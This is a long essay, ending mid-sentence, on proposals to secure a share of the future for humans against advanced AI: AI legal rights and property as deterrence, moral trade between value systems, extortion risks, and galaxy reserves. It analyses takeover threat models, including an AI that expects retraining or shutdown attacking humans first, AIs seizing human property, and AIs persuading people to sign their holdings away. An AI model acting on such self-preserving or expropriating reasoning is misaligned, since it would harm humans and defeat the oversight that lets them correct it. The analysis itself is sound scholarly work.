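*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, concentrates on making trade worth more. They released a draft in 2024, and the Virginia Law Review published the final version in 2026. They want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can.

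### Why both sides would attack

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ somewhat from the company's, every hour it spends on its own goals costs the company money. The company will want to retrain it or switch it off, and the police and courts would support that. An AI that expects this has a reason to disable humans before they act.

Salib and Goldstein reduce the situation to a game in which each side either attacks, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own projects. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

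| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

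The threat of punishment doesn't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose, but a right not to be deleted might. Suppose this right raises the payoff of AIs that submit to human exploitation from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. AIs then do better by submitting than by attacking, and humans still do better by exploiting them than by ignoring them. But if exploitation yielded only 3,999 in total, no such right could work, because AIs would need more than 1,000 to prefer submitting and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything it gives to AIs is taken from humans.

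### Peace after 1,667 sales

In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 3 if they complete a sale and 1 if they don't trade. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, so nobody sells. If courts make cheats pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both parties honor the agreement.

A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But an AI could repeatedly sell vaccine designs for computing time, and a court could handle a dispute over any one sale. An attack would end all future sales. After 1,667 sales, each side would have earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

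This sum gives distant sales the same weight as immediate ones. If later gains are discounted at more than a very low rate, no number of sales would be enough, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number required. If each sale is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A 0.06% risk at each sale that trade will stop for good has the same effect as discounting each sale by 0.06%. With one sale a day, trade could therefore keep the peace only if the risk of its stopping were below about 20% a year. Larger or more frequent sales would make this condition easier to meet, and Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts.

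Even profitable trade leaves a second stable outcome, as they acknowledge. A side that expects an attack should still attack, since 1,000 is better than nothing. Let T be the total value of trade to each side, and q the probability it gives to the other side's remaining peaceful. Trading is the better choice if

q > 1,000 / (T − 4,000).

When T is 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure of the other, but when T is 10,000, a probability of 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

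They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, however, each group could keep producing things the other wanted.

### When human work is worth little

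Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights will not protect humans who have nothing to sell. AIs might buy land and minerals from humans, but only until they had bought all they wanted. After that, peace would depend on the value of human labour.

Comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable even if AIs did every job better. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. Any chip it uses to steer a repair robot can't be used to find primes. People can repair servers without using chips, so the AI would gain by hiring them in exchange for energy or medical discoveries. If it is short of energy instead, people compete with it for that energy. It would then do better to repair the servers itself, seize the power supply and let people starve.

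For a share meant to last billions of years, the energy shortage seems more likely. An AI with enough matter and energy can make more chips, but it can't make more matter or energy.

The proposal is meant for AIs of roughly human ability, including some well below or well above that level. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their abilities secret, because a sudden gain in power could make an attack worthwhile again.

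### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that AIs with property of their own would not take humans' property, because robbing any group of owners makes all the others less secure. His argument does not require human labour to be worth anything, since he expects humans to live entirely off what they own.

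Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and Alaska could not stop them by force. He thinks they hold back mainly because everybody would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated factories and farm produce and the economy collapsed. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

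AIs might share this fear because they too will become obsolete. An older model may have savings from years of work but no longer be able to earn anything. If it had helped to establish that it is acceptable to rob those who are no longer useful, newer models could rob it too.

A short calculation shows how strong the fear has to be. Suppose humans own a fraction h of everything, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's holdings are multiplied by 1/(1 − h). If the precedent also gives each AI a probability d of later losing everything, an AI with linear values gains from the seizure only if

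(1 − d) / (1 − h) > 1, which means d < h.

When humans hold 0.01% of resources, they are protected if an AI thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that it would be next to lose its property. When they hold 90%, as they might in the early years, the AI would have to think that chance was 90%. Assadi's argument is therefore weak in the early years, while Salib and Goldstein's is strongest then, because people still have work to sell.

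Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, made a related argument in the first post of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*. He compares AIs to Americans with six-figure incomes, who pay roughly 20% of their income to old people through taxes. They pay because emigrating or becoming outlaws would be worse, not out of love for pensioners, though they might well leave if the tax were 99%. Similarly, he argues, an AI that left to build its own economy in the desert would fall behind AIs that stayed and leased factories from humans.

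The comparison with pensioners leaves out that they can vote and were once the taxpayers' age, both of which protect them. A reader of Patel's post objected that groups that lose all their economic power hardly ever keep their political power, and gave Europe's aristocracy as an example. The advantage of leasing factories from humans would also disappear once AIs had built better ones.

### A rule that leaves out only humans

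In episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan questioned Assadi about these claims. He first objected that property rights are useful because they encourage owners to work and invest, and humans would be doing neither. AIs could rob everyone who produces nothing and spare everyone else. Assadi replied that today's productive AIs will expect to be unproductive later. This expectation depends on continued progress and on older AIs being unable to keep up through upgrades. Assadi suggested that if AIs could be upgraded indefinitely, perhaps humans could too, but Filan thought upgrading humans would be harder because nobody designed the human brain for it.

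Assadi and Filan then considered a case in which AIs that would never become obsolete do 60% of all work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might go on strike if they saw humans robbed, or destroy their own computers to leave nothing worth stealing. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could use captured computers to run more copies of themselves, which gives them a reason for conquest that the rest of America doesn't have with Alaska.

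A rule that only AIs may own property would endanger humans more than a rule that the useless may not, because it would not threaten AIs that become outdated. If every AI trusted the rule, d would be zero, and AIs would gain from robbing humans however little humans owned. Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world into AIs and humans. He expects many kinds of AI to work alongside humans in mixed organisations, and notes that most possible divisions between groups never lead to war. He thinks the division between AIs and humans would become much more natural if humans kept AIs as slaves.

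This answer is more convincing while humans and AIs own things together. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign lenders could not recover what these merchants owed them and became reluctant to deal with Portuguese traders at all. AIs that took human shares in a company they partly owned might do similar damage to themselves. But AIs could take a galaxy inhabited only by humans without disturbing any contract among AIs, so Assadi's argument protects a stake in the common economy better than a separate territory.

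AIs might also cooperate so much better than humans that they would form a system of their own. Assadi compared this gap to the one between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man could not understand Amazon's legal and software systems, but Amazon doesn't rob him. Filan offered pigs as a counterexample. They arguably understand not wanting to die, yet people kill them, and hardly anyone stops for fear of setting an example for future AIs. Assadi answered that animals don't follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat humans.

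Filan also worried about a chain reaction. Each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of trying to seize some human property, but once one had succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. If their decisions were independent, 139 AIs would be enough to make at least one attempt more likely than not. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that AIs would police one another.

AIs might take most of the human share without taking all of it. Assadi described Thomas Jefferson's plan to persuade Native American nations to take up intensive farming and then acquire most of the land they no longer needed, perhaps 90% of it. Assadi called this a semi-coerced sale and thought it was economically rational, though he didn't say it was just. A human share could shrink in the same way. Humans with 0.01% of the endowment could lose 90% of that share and still have far more than they needed,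 but five such losses would leave them with about one galaxy.

Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thought most of the remaining risk came from a single AI or a close-knit group that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and so has no trading partners to alarm.

### Who would own the galaxies

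In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen attacked the idea that shares in AI companies would one day buy galaxies. Some writers, including Patel, were already discussing how to handle the inequality this would create. Lermen argued that property rights are entries in government databases that matter only because somebody is prepared to uphold them by force, and that a superintelligence would have more force than any government. He gave the example of the Aztecs, who were rich but lost their gold to the stronger Spanish. Several AIs might agree to respect one another's property, he argued, but humans would not be parties to the agreement. Even AIs that honoured human contracts could persuade people to sign everything away.

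Scott Alexander agreed that the survival of property was far from obvious but defended it as one scenario worth considering. If AIs have the wrong goals, he wrote, nobody gets anything. But companies are training models to follow a written specification, with instructions such as serving users well and obeying the law, rather than to work out what is good and redistribute all wealth accordingly. If that method kept working, he argued, politicians would ask obedient superintelligences for advice, and governments and money would carry on much as before, because the people in charge would benefit from keeping them and nobody would have time to design a replacement. A chief executive who wanted to rule the world would first have to change the specification, either in public or with the help of staff who might report it.

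In Alexander's scenario, AIs respect property because people have trained them to obey the law, whereas in Assadi's they do so out of self-interest. If Alexander is right, property law would mainly protect humans from one another. Other commenters doubted that it could do even that, since a small committee controlling an obedient superintelligence could divide the universe among its own members. One thought such a committee might base the division on existing shareholdings for convenience, but put the probability that property rights would not matter at more than 90%.

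The formula would also leave out most people. A reserved share is meant for humans in general, but people who own no stock in an AI company would get nothing from a division by shareholding unless taxes or gifts passed some of it on to them.

### Losing the share by lawful means

Humans could also keep every legal right and still lose most of what they own. Besides the danger that digital minds will outvote them, they may save less than other owners or earn less on their savings.

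Suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth. They and the AIs both earn 5% a year on their wealth, and the AIs spend 1% of theirs each year. The table shows the human share under different assumptions. It leaves out wages, which would all go to AIs and speed up the decline.

| Human behaviour | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 3% of their wealth every year | 56% | 16% | 0.05% |
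| Never spend more than in the first year | 90% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Same fixed spending, but humans earn 4% and AIs 6% | 48% | 25% | 2% |

In the first row, humans are about 20,000 times richer after 500 years, although their share has almost vanished. They could buy as many manufactured goods as they liked, but they could afford less land and starlight every year, because the supply is fixed and the price would rise with the total wealth of all bidders. In the second row, people whose wants are easily satisfied save nearly everything they earn, and their share eventually grows. The third row shows how much humans could lose by being slightly worse investors, as they likely would be if AIs ran the economy. Patel's critical reader similarly warned that it is hard to hold a stake that tracks the whole economy, since new companies might belong entirely to the AIs that founded them.

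A land tax could remove humans from a territory more directly. A region might earn its human inhabitants 1 unit a year but be able to bring in 100 if they rented it to AIs. At an interest rate of 5%, it would sell for about 2,000. A 1% tax on that value would be 20 a year, twenty times what the inhabitants earn. If they paid by selling land, they would have to sell nearly 1% of it every year and would lose half in about 70 years.

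The fear of being next would do little to stop such a tax, because the tax would apply to everybody at the same rate and owners who put their land to its most profitable use could easily pay. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies out of existence, because that would destroy the gains from trading with them. This reasoning does not protect people who produce nothing. An exemption for human territory would protect them, but only while lawmakers kept it.

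American law also once removed protections from land reserved for Native nations. From 1887, the government divided many reservations into private plots and sold off land it classed as surplus. After owners received full title, they could sell their plots or lose them for unpaid taxes. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

### What happened to land reserved for weaker peoples

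Assadi thinks stronger societies have seldom taken everything from weaker ones. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and in the interview he added that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He also described a Mongol plan to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the Mongols to tax the people instead. But this example gives little reassurance to humans who live off their savings, because the Mongols spared the Chinese for the taxes their work would yield.

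Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything served the takers' interests. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had very simple technology when the British arrived around 1800. After a brief war, the colonists moved the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Assadi argues that the two sides shared no legal system and that the Tasmanians had no authorities who could negotiate.

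However, the colonists did negotiate. Their agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the survivors to leave for Flinders Island. In 1846, eight people living there petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that Robinson had made an agreement with them and that they had kept their side of it. Tasmania is therefore a warning about promises between very unequal parties as well as about a missing legal system. (Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in the state today.)

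The Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868 resembles a reserved share more closely. The United States set aside a large territory, including the Black Hills, for the exclusive use of the Sioux. Under the treaty, the Sioux could give up any of this land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. In 1874, an army expedition reported gold in the hills. The army turned prospectors away at first, but the government soon stopped enforcing the boundary. Congress then refused to fund more food rations, on which many Sioux depended, until they surrendered the hills. Only about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the land in 1877.

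The treaty was very clear, but only the stronger party could enforce it, and the gold made the land worth far more to that party. A new use for some kind of star or planet could likewise make a human galaxy worth far more to AIs. The rations show another danger, which is that AIs could make humans who depended on them for an income trade their territory for it.

In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of $17.1 million plus 5% simple interest, about $106 million in total. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. With compound interest, the sum would have been about $2.6 billion. If a legal system survives a theft, its courts may eventually condemn it, but by then compensation may be a small part of what the property could have earned.

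Cases like these count against the claim that robbing one group makes all property insecure. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery in the 1830s, and the settlers went on buying land and investing in it. According to Assadi, removing the Cherokee led nations further west to stop trusting the United States and fight harder. Those nations were in a similar position to the Cherokee and learned to fear being next. An AI would be deterred only if it saw itself in their position rather than the settlers'. The cases can't show how likely AIs are to keep a promise, because all the parties were human, the settlers wanted land to live on, and writers on each side choose the examples that suit them.

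### Opposition to AI ownership

Property law could protect humans in this way only if governments first recognised AIs as owners. One objection is that this would blur who is responsible for what an AI does. In a message to the AI for Good summit in July 2025, Pope Leo XIV placed that responsibility on the people who develop, manage and use AI. If AIs had legal rights, a company might let an AI sign its contracts and leave anyone harmed to sue an AI that has no money.

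Salib and Goldstein see property as a way to make AIs accountable, because a court can deter an AI with fines only if it has something to lose. The law could also keep the company liable alongside the AI, which would answer much of the objection. The timing is harder to settle, because the case for holding humans responsible is strongest now, while they still direct what AIs do, but Assadi's protection requires AIs to have built up property under human law before they become strong enough to ignore that law.

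## Trade between moral views as a route to a split, 2025

If people hold claims to the galaxies and want different things from them, voluntary trade could leave humans the Milky Way without relying on generosity or fear of conflict.

### Early accounts of moral trade

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, described two groups racing to build the first AI able to take over the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. If total victory is worth 100 and each side has an even chance of it, each can expect 50. But if the welfarists agreed to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that ecologists care about least, each side might get 60 for certain. Tomasik accepted that the stronger side would get better terms. If the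 ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, one standard bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, would give them about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria, a vegetarian, gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return her friend Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals, stops eating meat. Both think the world is better for the deal. Ord considered lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Victoria must know that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have given up meat anyway. Ord added that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, people should break such a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation would not suffer. A hedonist's promise of a galaxy is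 hard to trust for the same reason.

### How a minority could buy most of the galaxies

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill applied the idea to the whole cosmic endowment in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. They doubt that most people will ever agree on what makes a future good. They think the most likely route to a very good future is for a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, to reach the right moral view and then trade with everyone else.

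In their main example, most people would be content with common-sense utopia, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Each group then has a future nearly as good as it could be. Trade might lead to this result even if one group were far smaller than the other. Similarly, a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait owns only a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money.

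In a simple model, both sides gain from a trade even if only 1% of people are utilitarians. Suppose everyone starts with an equal claim on every galaxy. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally, while the majority puts 99.9% of its value on the Milky Way and 0.1% on all the other galaxies together. If the utilitarians hand over their 1% of the Milky Way, the majority gains 0.999 points out of 100. In return, the majority gives up its 99% of the other galaxies, which it values at only 0.099 points. Its score rises from 99 to 99.9, and the utilitarians' score rises from 1 to almost 100.

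In this model, a minority can buy all the distant galaxies if its share of resources is larger than the fraction of value the majority assigns to them. A smaller minority can still buy some. If one person in a million were a utilitarian, utilitarians could get about 0.1% of the distant galaxies, a thousand times their original share.

Humans could use the same kind of trade if they were the minority. On Ord's estimate of 20 billion galaxies, a 0.01% claim on every galaxy adds up to two million galaxies' worth. Humans could exchange less than one galaxy's worth of this for the rest of the Milky Way, but only if the other side regarded galaxies as interchangeable and humans first had secure ownership of their 0.01%.

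Differences other than location also make trade possible. Forethought expects some groups to want rocky planets they can live on, and others to want to preserve beautiful regions of space. People also differ in how much they discount the future. Someone who discounts it by 1% a year would place almost no value on a galaxy that takes 2.5 million years to reach, and would trade a claim to it for a small benefit today.

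Attitudes to risk differ too. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens have already settled any given distant galaxy. Someone with linear values would gain by swapping one safe galaxy for three distant ones. Someone who needs only one galaxy would gain by trading the three for the safe one, because there is a one-in-eight chance that aliens have settled all three.

Forethought mostly envisions bargaining before anyone has settled much of space, so the parties would exchange claims and options. It also thinks superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable and find good deals with little effort. Unbreakable contracts would stop the utilitarians from taking the Milky Way back later, but they would not solve Ord's other problem of knowing what people would have done without the deal. A group with no interest in distant galaxies could pretend to want them to get something from the utilitarians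 in exchange.

### When both sides want everything

The gains from trade mostly disappear if both sides hold linear values. Suppose two groups each own half of every galaxy, and each regards the other's use of a galaxy as worthless. The first group, which has linear values, offers its half of the Milky Way for the second group's half of all the other galaxies. The table gives the first group's score and then the second's.

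| Second group's values | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable, as in the model above | 50 and 50 | almost 100 and 99.9 |
| Linear | 50 and 50 | almost 100 and 0.000000005 |

A linear second group would refuse. It would part with a galaxy only for another galaxy, and that would leave both scores at 50.

Two such groups would have no reason to agree on a split except to avoid the damage from fighting. Tomasik pointed out that some values even favour a fight. If the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size, half of all matter would produce only a quarter of the possible value, while an even chance of getting all the matter would be worth half that value.

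Two linear views can still gain from trade if the same resources serve both. In Forethought's example, one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom, and they could share a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose that, for the same resources, this society is worth a fraction h of each group's ideal. If the groups split 100 units of resources evenly and pursue their own ideals, each scores 50. If they put everything into the shared society, each scores 100h, so they gain only if h is above one half. Even if h were 1, their scores would only double.

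Forethought thinks such a match is unlikely, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific. Similar views may be especially hard to combine. For example, suppose Annie and Bob both value worship but disagree about which god deserves it, so no act of worship satisfies them both. Either of them could probably trade more profitably with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Two hedonists could have the same difficulty as Annie and Bob if they disagreed about which experiences are best.

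### Other bidders for the distant galaxies

Some people who are not utilitarians would also want as many galaxies as possible. They might want ever more copies of themselves, more shrines to their own image, or a larger collection of galaxies for its own sake. Forethought acknowledges that linear values, which count each additional galaxy as worth as much as the last, are rare today and that the people who hold them are unusually altruistic. But it expects these values to spread as people reflect with the help of superintelligence and as growing wealth satisfies their other wants.

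Wealth alone may not make people more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. This is weak evidence about how people a billion times richer would behave, but it doesn't suggest that people become mostly altruistic once their ordinary wants are met.

The essay's rough guess is that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with linear values of any kind. This implies that about a tenth of everyone will have linear values. If everyone else sold their distant galaxies and the linear tenth divided them according to wealth, trade would increase the altruists' holdings only about tenfold. With one altruist per thousand people, altruists would end up with 1% of the distant galaxies, far less than in the model where they were the only buyers.

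This is bad for altruists but not for people who only want to keep the Milky Way. Those people can sell their other claims to anyone, and they would get more in return if there were more bidders.

### Extortion

A voluntary trade leaves both parties better off than if they had never met, but a threat does not. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her.

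Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values or refuse to produce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about this than about threats to cause a specific harm, which generally give more leverage for the same resources. They calculate the effect of using 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future's value falls from 100 to 98, with one point lost for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the value falls to −1, which makes the future worse than nothing.

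MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. At ten times, the loss would be 11 points. Even a loss of 2 points is about 400 million times the loss, on a linear view, from leaving humans the Milky Way. A few executed threats could therefore reduce value by far more than generosity towards humans would, and could cancel the modest gains that sharing resources might bring on linear views.

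Extortion can do damage even if nobody carries out a threat. People with the best moral views may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats. Even a small territory could give its owners a lot of leverage. If the owners of one galaxy threatened to fill it with suffering, a utilitarian who gave suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness would be willing to hand over up to about a hundred galaxies to prevent it. Somebody who cared only about suffering might hand over everything they had. The risk of such threats gives outsiders another reason to insist on inspecting a human reserve.

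The line between a trade and a threat is not always clear. Ord noted that a person who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that someone would pay him to stop. He thought this could remove much of the value of moral trade but probably wouldn't make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they believed made things worse. His reasoning doesn't apply to Alice, who can threaten Bob without waiting for an offer.

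Existing laws ban threats of violence, but they allow many other ways to pressure people. Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that such a system would last. It has not studied the subject in depth, and researchers publish little about it, partly because spreading the ideas could make threats more likely. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of the risk.

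### Results for different moral views

Forethought then asks whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, one with at least half the value of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The answer depends on which moral view is correct. A view is bounded above if it limits how good a future can be, and unbounded if more resources can always add value. The table covers the case where executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

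| Correct moral view | Chance of a mostly great future | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, bads not much weightier than goods | Likely | A limited amount of resources achieves most of the value |
| Bounded above, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Executed threats cancel much of the good |
| Bounded above, goods and bads added up separately | Unlikely | Bads can reach their own limit or have none |
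| Unbounded above, bads not much weightier | Uncertain | It depends on sharing resources with other views |
| Unbounded above, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Executed threats cancel much of the good |

To explain the third row, suppose goods can add at most 100 points and bads can subtract at most 100. A civilisation with billions of galaxies might reach both limits, and the total would then be zero, however small the share of resources that produced the bads. Without a limit on bads, the total would probably be negative.

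If people could prevent the worst threats, only the linear views would still fall short. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice. Like Bostrom and colleagues, it also recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easily satisfied, partly because nobody can be sure which view is correct. The strength of this reason depends on how one weighs fully satisfying one of those views against a tiny loss on a linear view, which the essay doesn't settle.

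Timing could determine whether people agree to such a share. Forethought points out that a bargain made now could give many people most of what they want, because they would soon have enough of the goods they lack. Once they are very rich, they may care mainly about things they can never have enough of. Tomasik likewise thought the universe would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave.

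Politics could prevent the trade. If a few people hold all the power, it may be that none of them holds the best moral views. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, as most rich countries ban the distribution of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. If the majority kept the Milky Way and outlawed hedonium everywhere else, a hedonist would have little reason to buy the other galaxies.

Will MacAskill wrote in a summary of the essay that moral convergence among some people, combined with trade, is a good reason for optimism, leaving aside the risk of vast suffering. His best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 5% to 10% of its potential value on average, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%.

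### Replies and a new proposal

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade matters only if some people, but not everyone, have correct moral views and those people have significant power, a combination the critic considers very specific and perhaps unlikely. The essay's own guess partly supports the objection, because if one person in a million had the right view, a tenfold gain would leave that group with a hundred-thousandth of the distant galaxies. But people don't need the correct morality to gain from trade, so the objection barely weakens the case for a human share.

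The same critic complains that the series neglects futures worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they considered them very unlikely or unimportant. The possibility of such futures gives people selling their claims to distant galaxies a reason to put conditions on what the buyers do there.

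Another reader in the thread asked why, if trade will probably fail to reach the best futures, anyone should aim for them instead of making steady improvements. Moorhouse hoped that similar actions, such as preventing a concentration of power, would serve both aims. He also mentioned a disagreement between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who want worthy successors to replace humanity, and thought the two groups might be able to trade. Reserving a galaxy for humans is an obvious compromise, though he did not propose it.

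Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a way for people with linear values to gain from cooperation. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values using a galaxy to simulate themselves a thousand times as much as using it for a shared good, such as happy civilisations, and cares nothing for other people's simulations. If they act alone, they all simulate themselves and each scores 1. If they all fund the shared good, a million galaxies go towards it and each scores 1,000. This works because they all value the shared good, whereas the groups in the earlier table had no values in common.

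Each person would do slightly better, scoring almost 1,001, by letting the others pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses. If only 90% need to sign, each person can hope that enough others will. People might even change their own values so that nobody asks them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax everyone to pay for goods that voters share.

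A worked example in the same piece includes ordinary satiable wants. Ten billion people have $10,000 each. A person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what they spend on their own basic goods, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. Without coordination, each spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on simulations. If everyone must contribute equally, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good and adds 0.05 to their utility, twice what a dollar of simulations adds. They then keep $100 each for basic goods and give $9,900 to the shared good.

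People in this example would choose to keep only 1% of their resources for ordinary wants, but this result depends on the assumed preferences. People who always spend the same fraction of their income on shared goods, as many seem to do today, would not give more if coordination made those goods cheaper. The benefit also requires shared values, which humans and AIs might not have. If they did have some, a human galaxy that paid no taxes would get the shared good for free, and taxpayers would have a reason to demand a contribution from it.

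## Plans for a planet or galaxy kept for humans, up to 2026

A society could promise humans a place of their own before any trade in galaxies begins. *Sanctuary for Humans*, an online essay, proposes keeping Earth or the Solar System for everyone now alive. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* (2026), the LessWrong author kh asks for a galaxy without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.) *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) instead proposes paying everyone an income from sunlight. The last column of the table uses Ord's figures for the cosmic endowment.

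| Proposal | What humans get | Who qualifies | Main rule | Fraction of the endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary | Earth or the Solar System | Everyone now alive | Only humans may use it | 10⁻²⁰ for the Sun's whole output |
| AGI-free galaxy | One galaxy, perhaps more | Every living person who chooses to move | No AGI except to enforce the ban, and no outside influence | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for one galaxy |
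| Solar income | Rent on an equal slice of sunlight | Everyone | Anyone who collects more than their slice pays for it | 10⁻²⁰, and others can still use the light |

### A refuge for clearer thinking

*Sanctuary for Humans* is mainly about how people will decide what to do with the resources not reserved for humans. The future might contain mostly biological humans like those alive today, or something much stranger, such as digital minds or hedonium. The stranger future could be far better, since digital minds may need far fewer resources. But people who expect to die in that future are poor judges of whether it would be better. The essay compares their position to reasoning with a gun pointed at your head, a threat that a guaranteed refuge would remove.

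The author counts a septillion (10²⁴) star systems within reach, at least ten times the upper end of Ord's estimate of the number of stars, but the refuge would take a trivial share on either figure. Even a hedonist should accept the refuge if it made a good decision very slightly more likely, but would lose that reason once people had decided. The same applies to the promise of a galaxy in Bostrom's story.

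The refuge would reassure only people who trusted the promise. It would also leave other biases in place, since many people want descendants and a familiar world as well as their own survival. People who knew they were safe might also become careless about galaxies they would never visit.

### Cutting a galaxy off

kh addresses anyone who lets AI improve itself or design its successors, and especially people who would happily put a system such as Anthropic's Claude in charge of the future. Whatever else they do, kh wants every living person to be able to move to a galaxy that bans AGI forever. The people who moved would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Its institutions would somehow have to function even if most of the people who used to run them had stayed behind. Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect the galaxy, and its inhabitants probably could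 not even see what had happened elsewhere. kh fears that highly capable AI, however benign, would change people's circumstances so abruptly that they could no longer work out for themselves how to live.

The expansion of space could provide the isolation. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the gaps between groups of galaxies will be growing too fast for anything to cross. kh suggests that the travellers could stay frozen until their galaxy was far enough from everyone else. Nothing outsiders sent after that would ever reach them, although light that had set out earlier would keep arriving, fainter and fainter. New stars should still be forming then.

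If the travellers woke much sooner, others would have to leave a large region around them empty. As space expands, the number of galaxies from which anything could still reach them will eventually fall by a factor of eight every 12 billion years. By Ord's figures, there would be about 4 billion such galaxies after 10 billion years and several hundred after 100 billion. Keeping them all empty would mean giving up far more than the one galaxy kh asks for. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* notes that expansion does not separate galaxies that gravity holds together. The reserve would therefore need to be a lone galaxy or a whole group, such as the Milky Way and its 54 companions.

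A galaxy cut off in this way would be safer from outsiders than any treaty could make it, because outsiders who changed their minds could not act on it. But somebody would have to guard the sleepers until the galaxy was cut off, which would take about eleven times the present age of the universe.

### How many people could claim a galaxy

kh thinks there are on the order of ten reachable galaxies for each living person, so a single galaxy for everyone who moves is a modest request. kh also proposes a minimum claim for each person of

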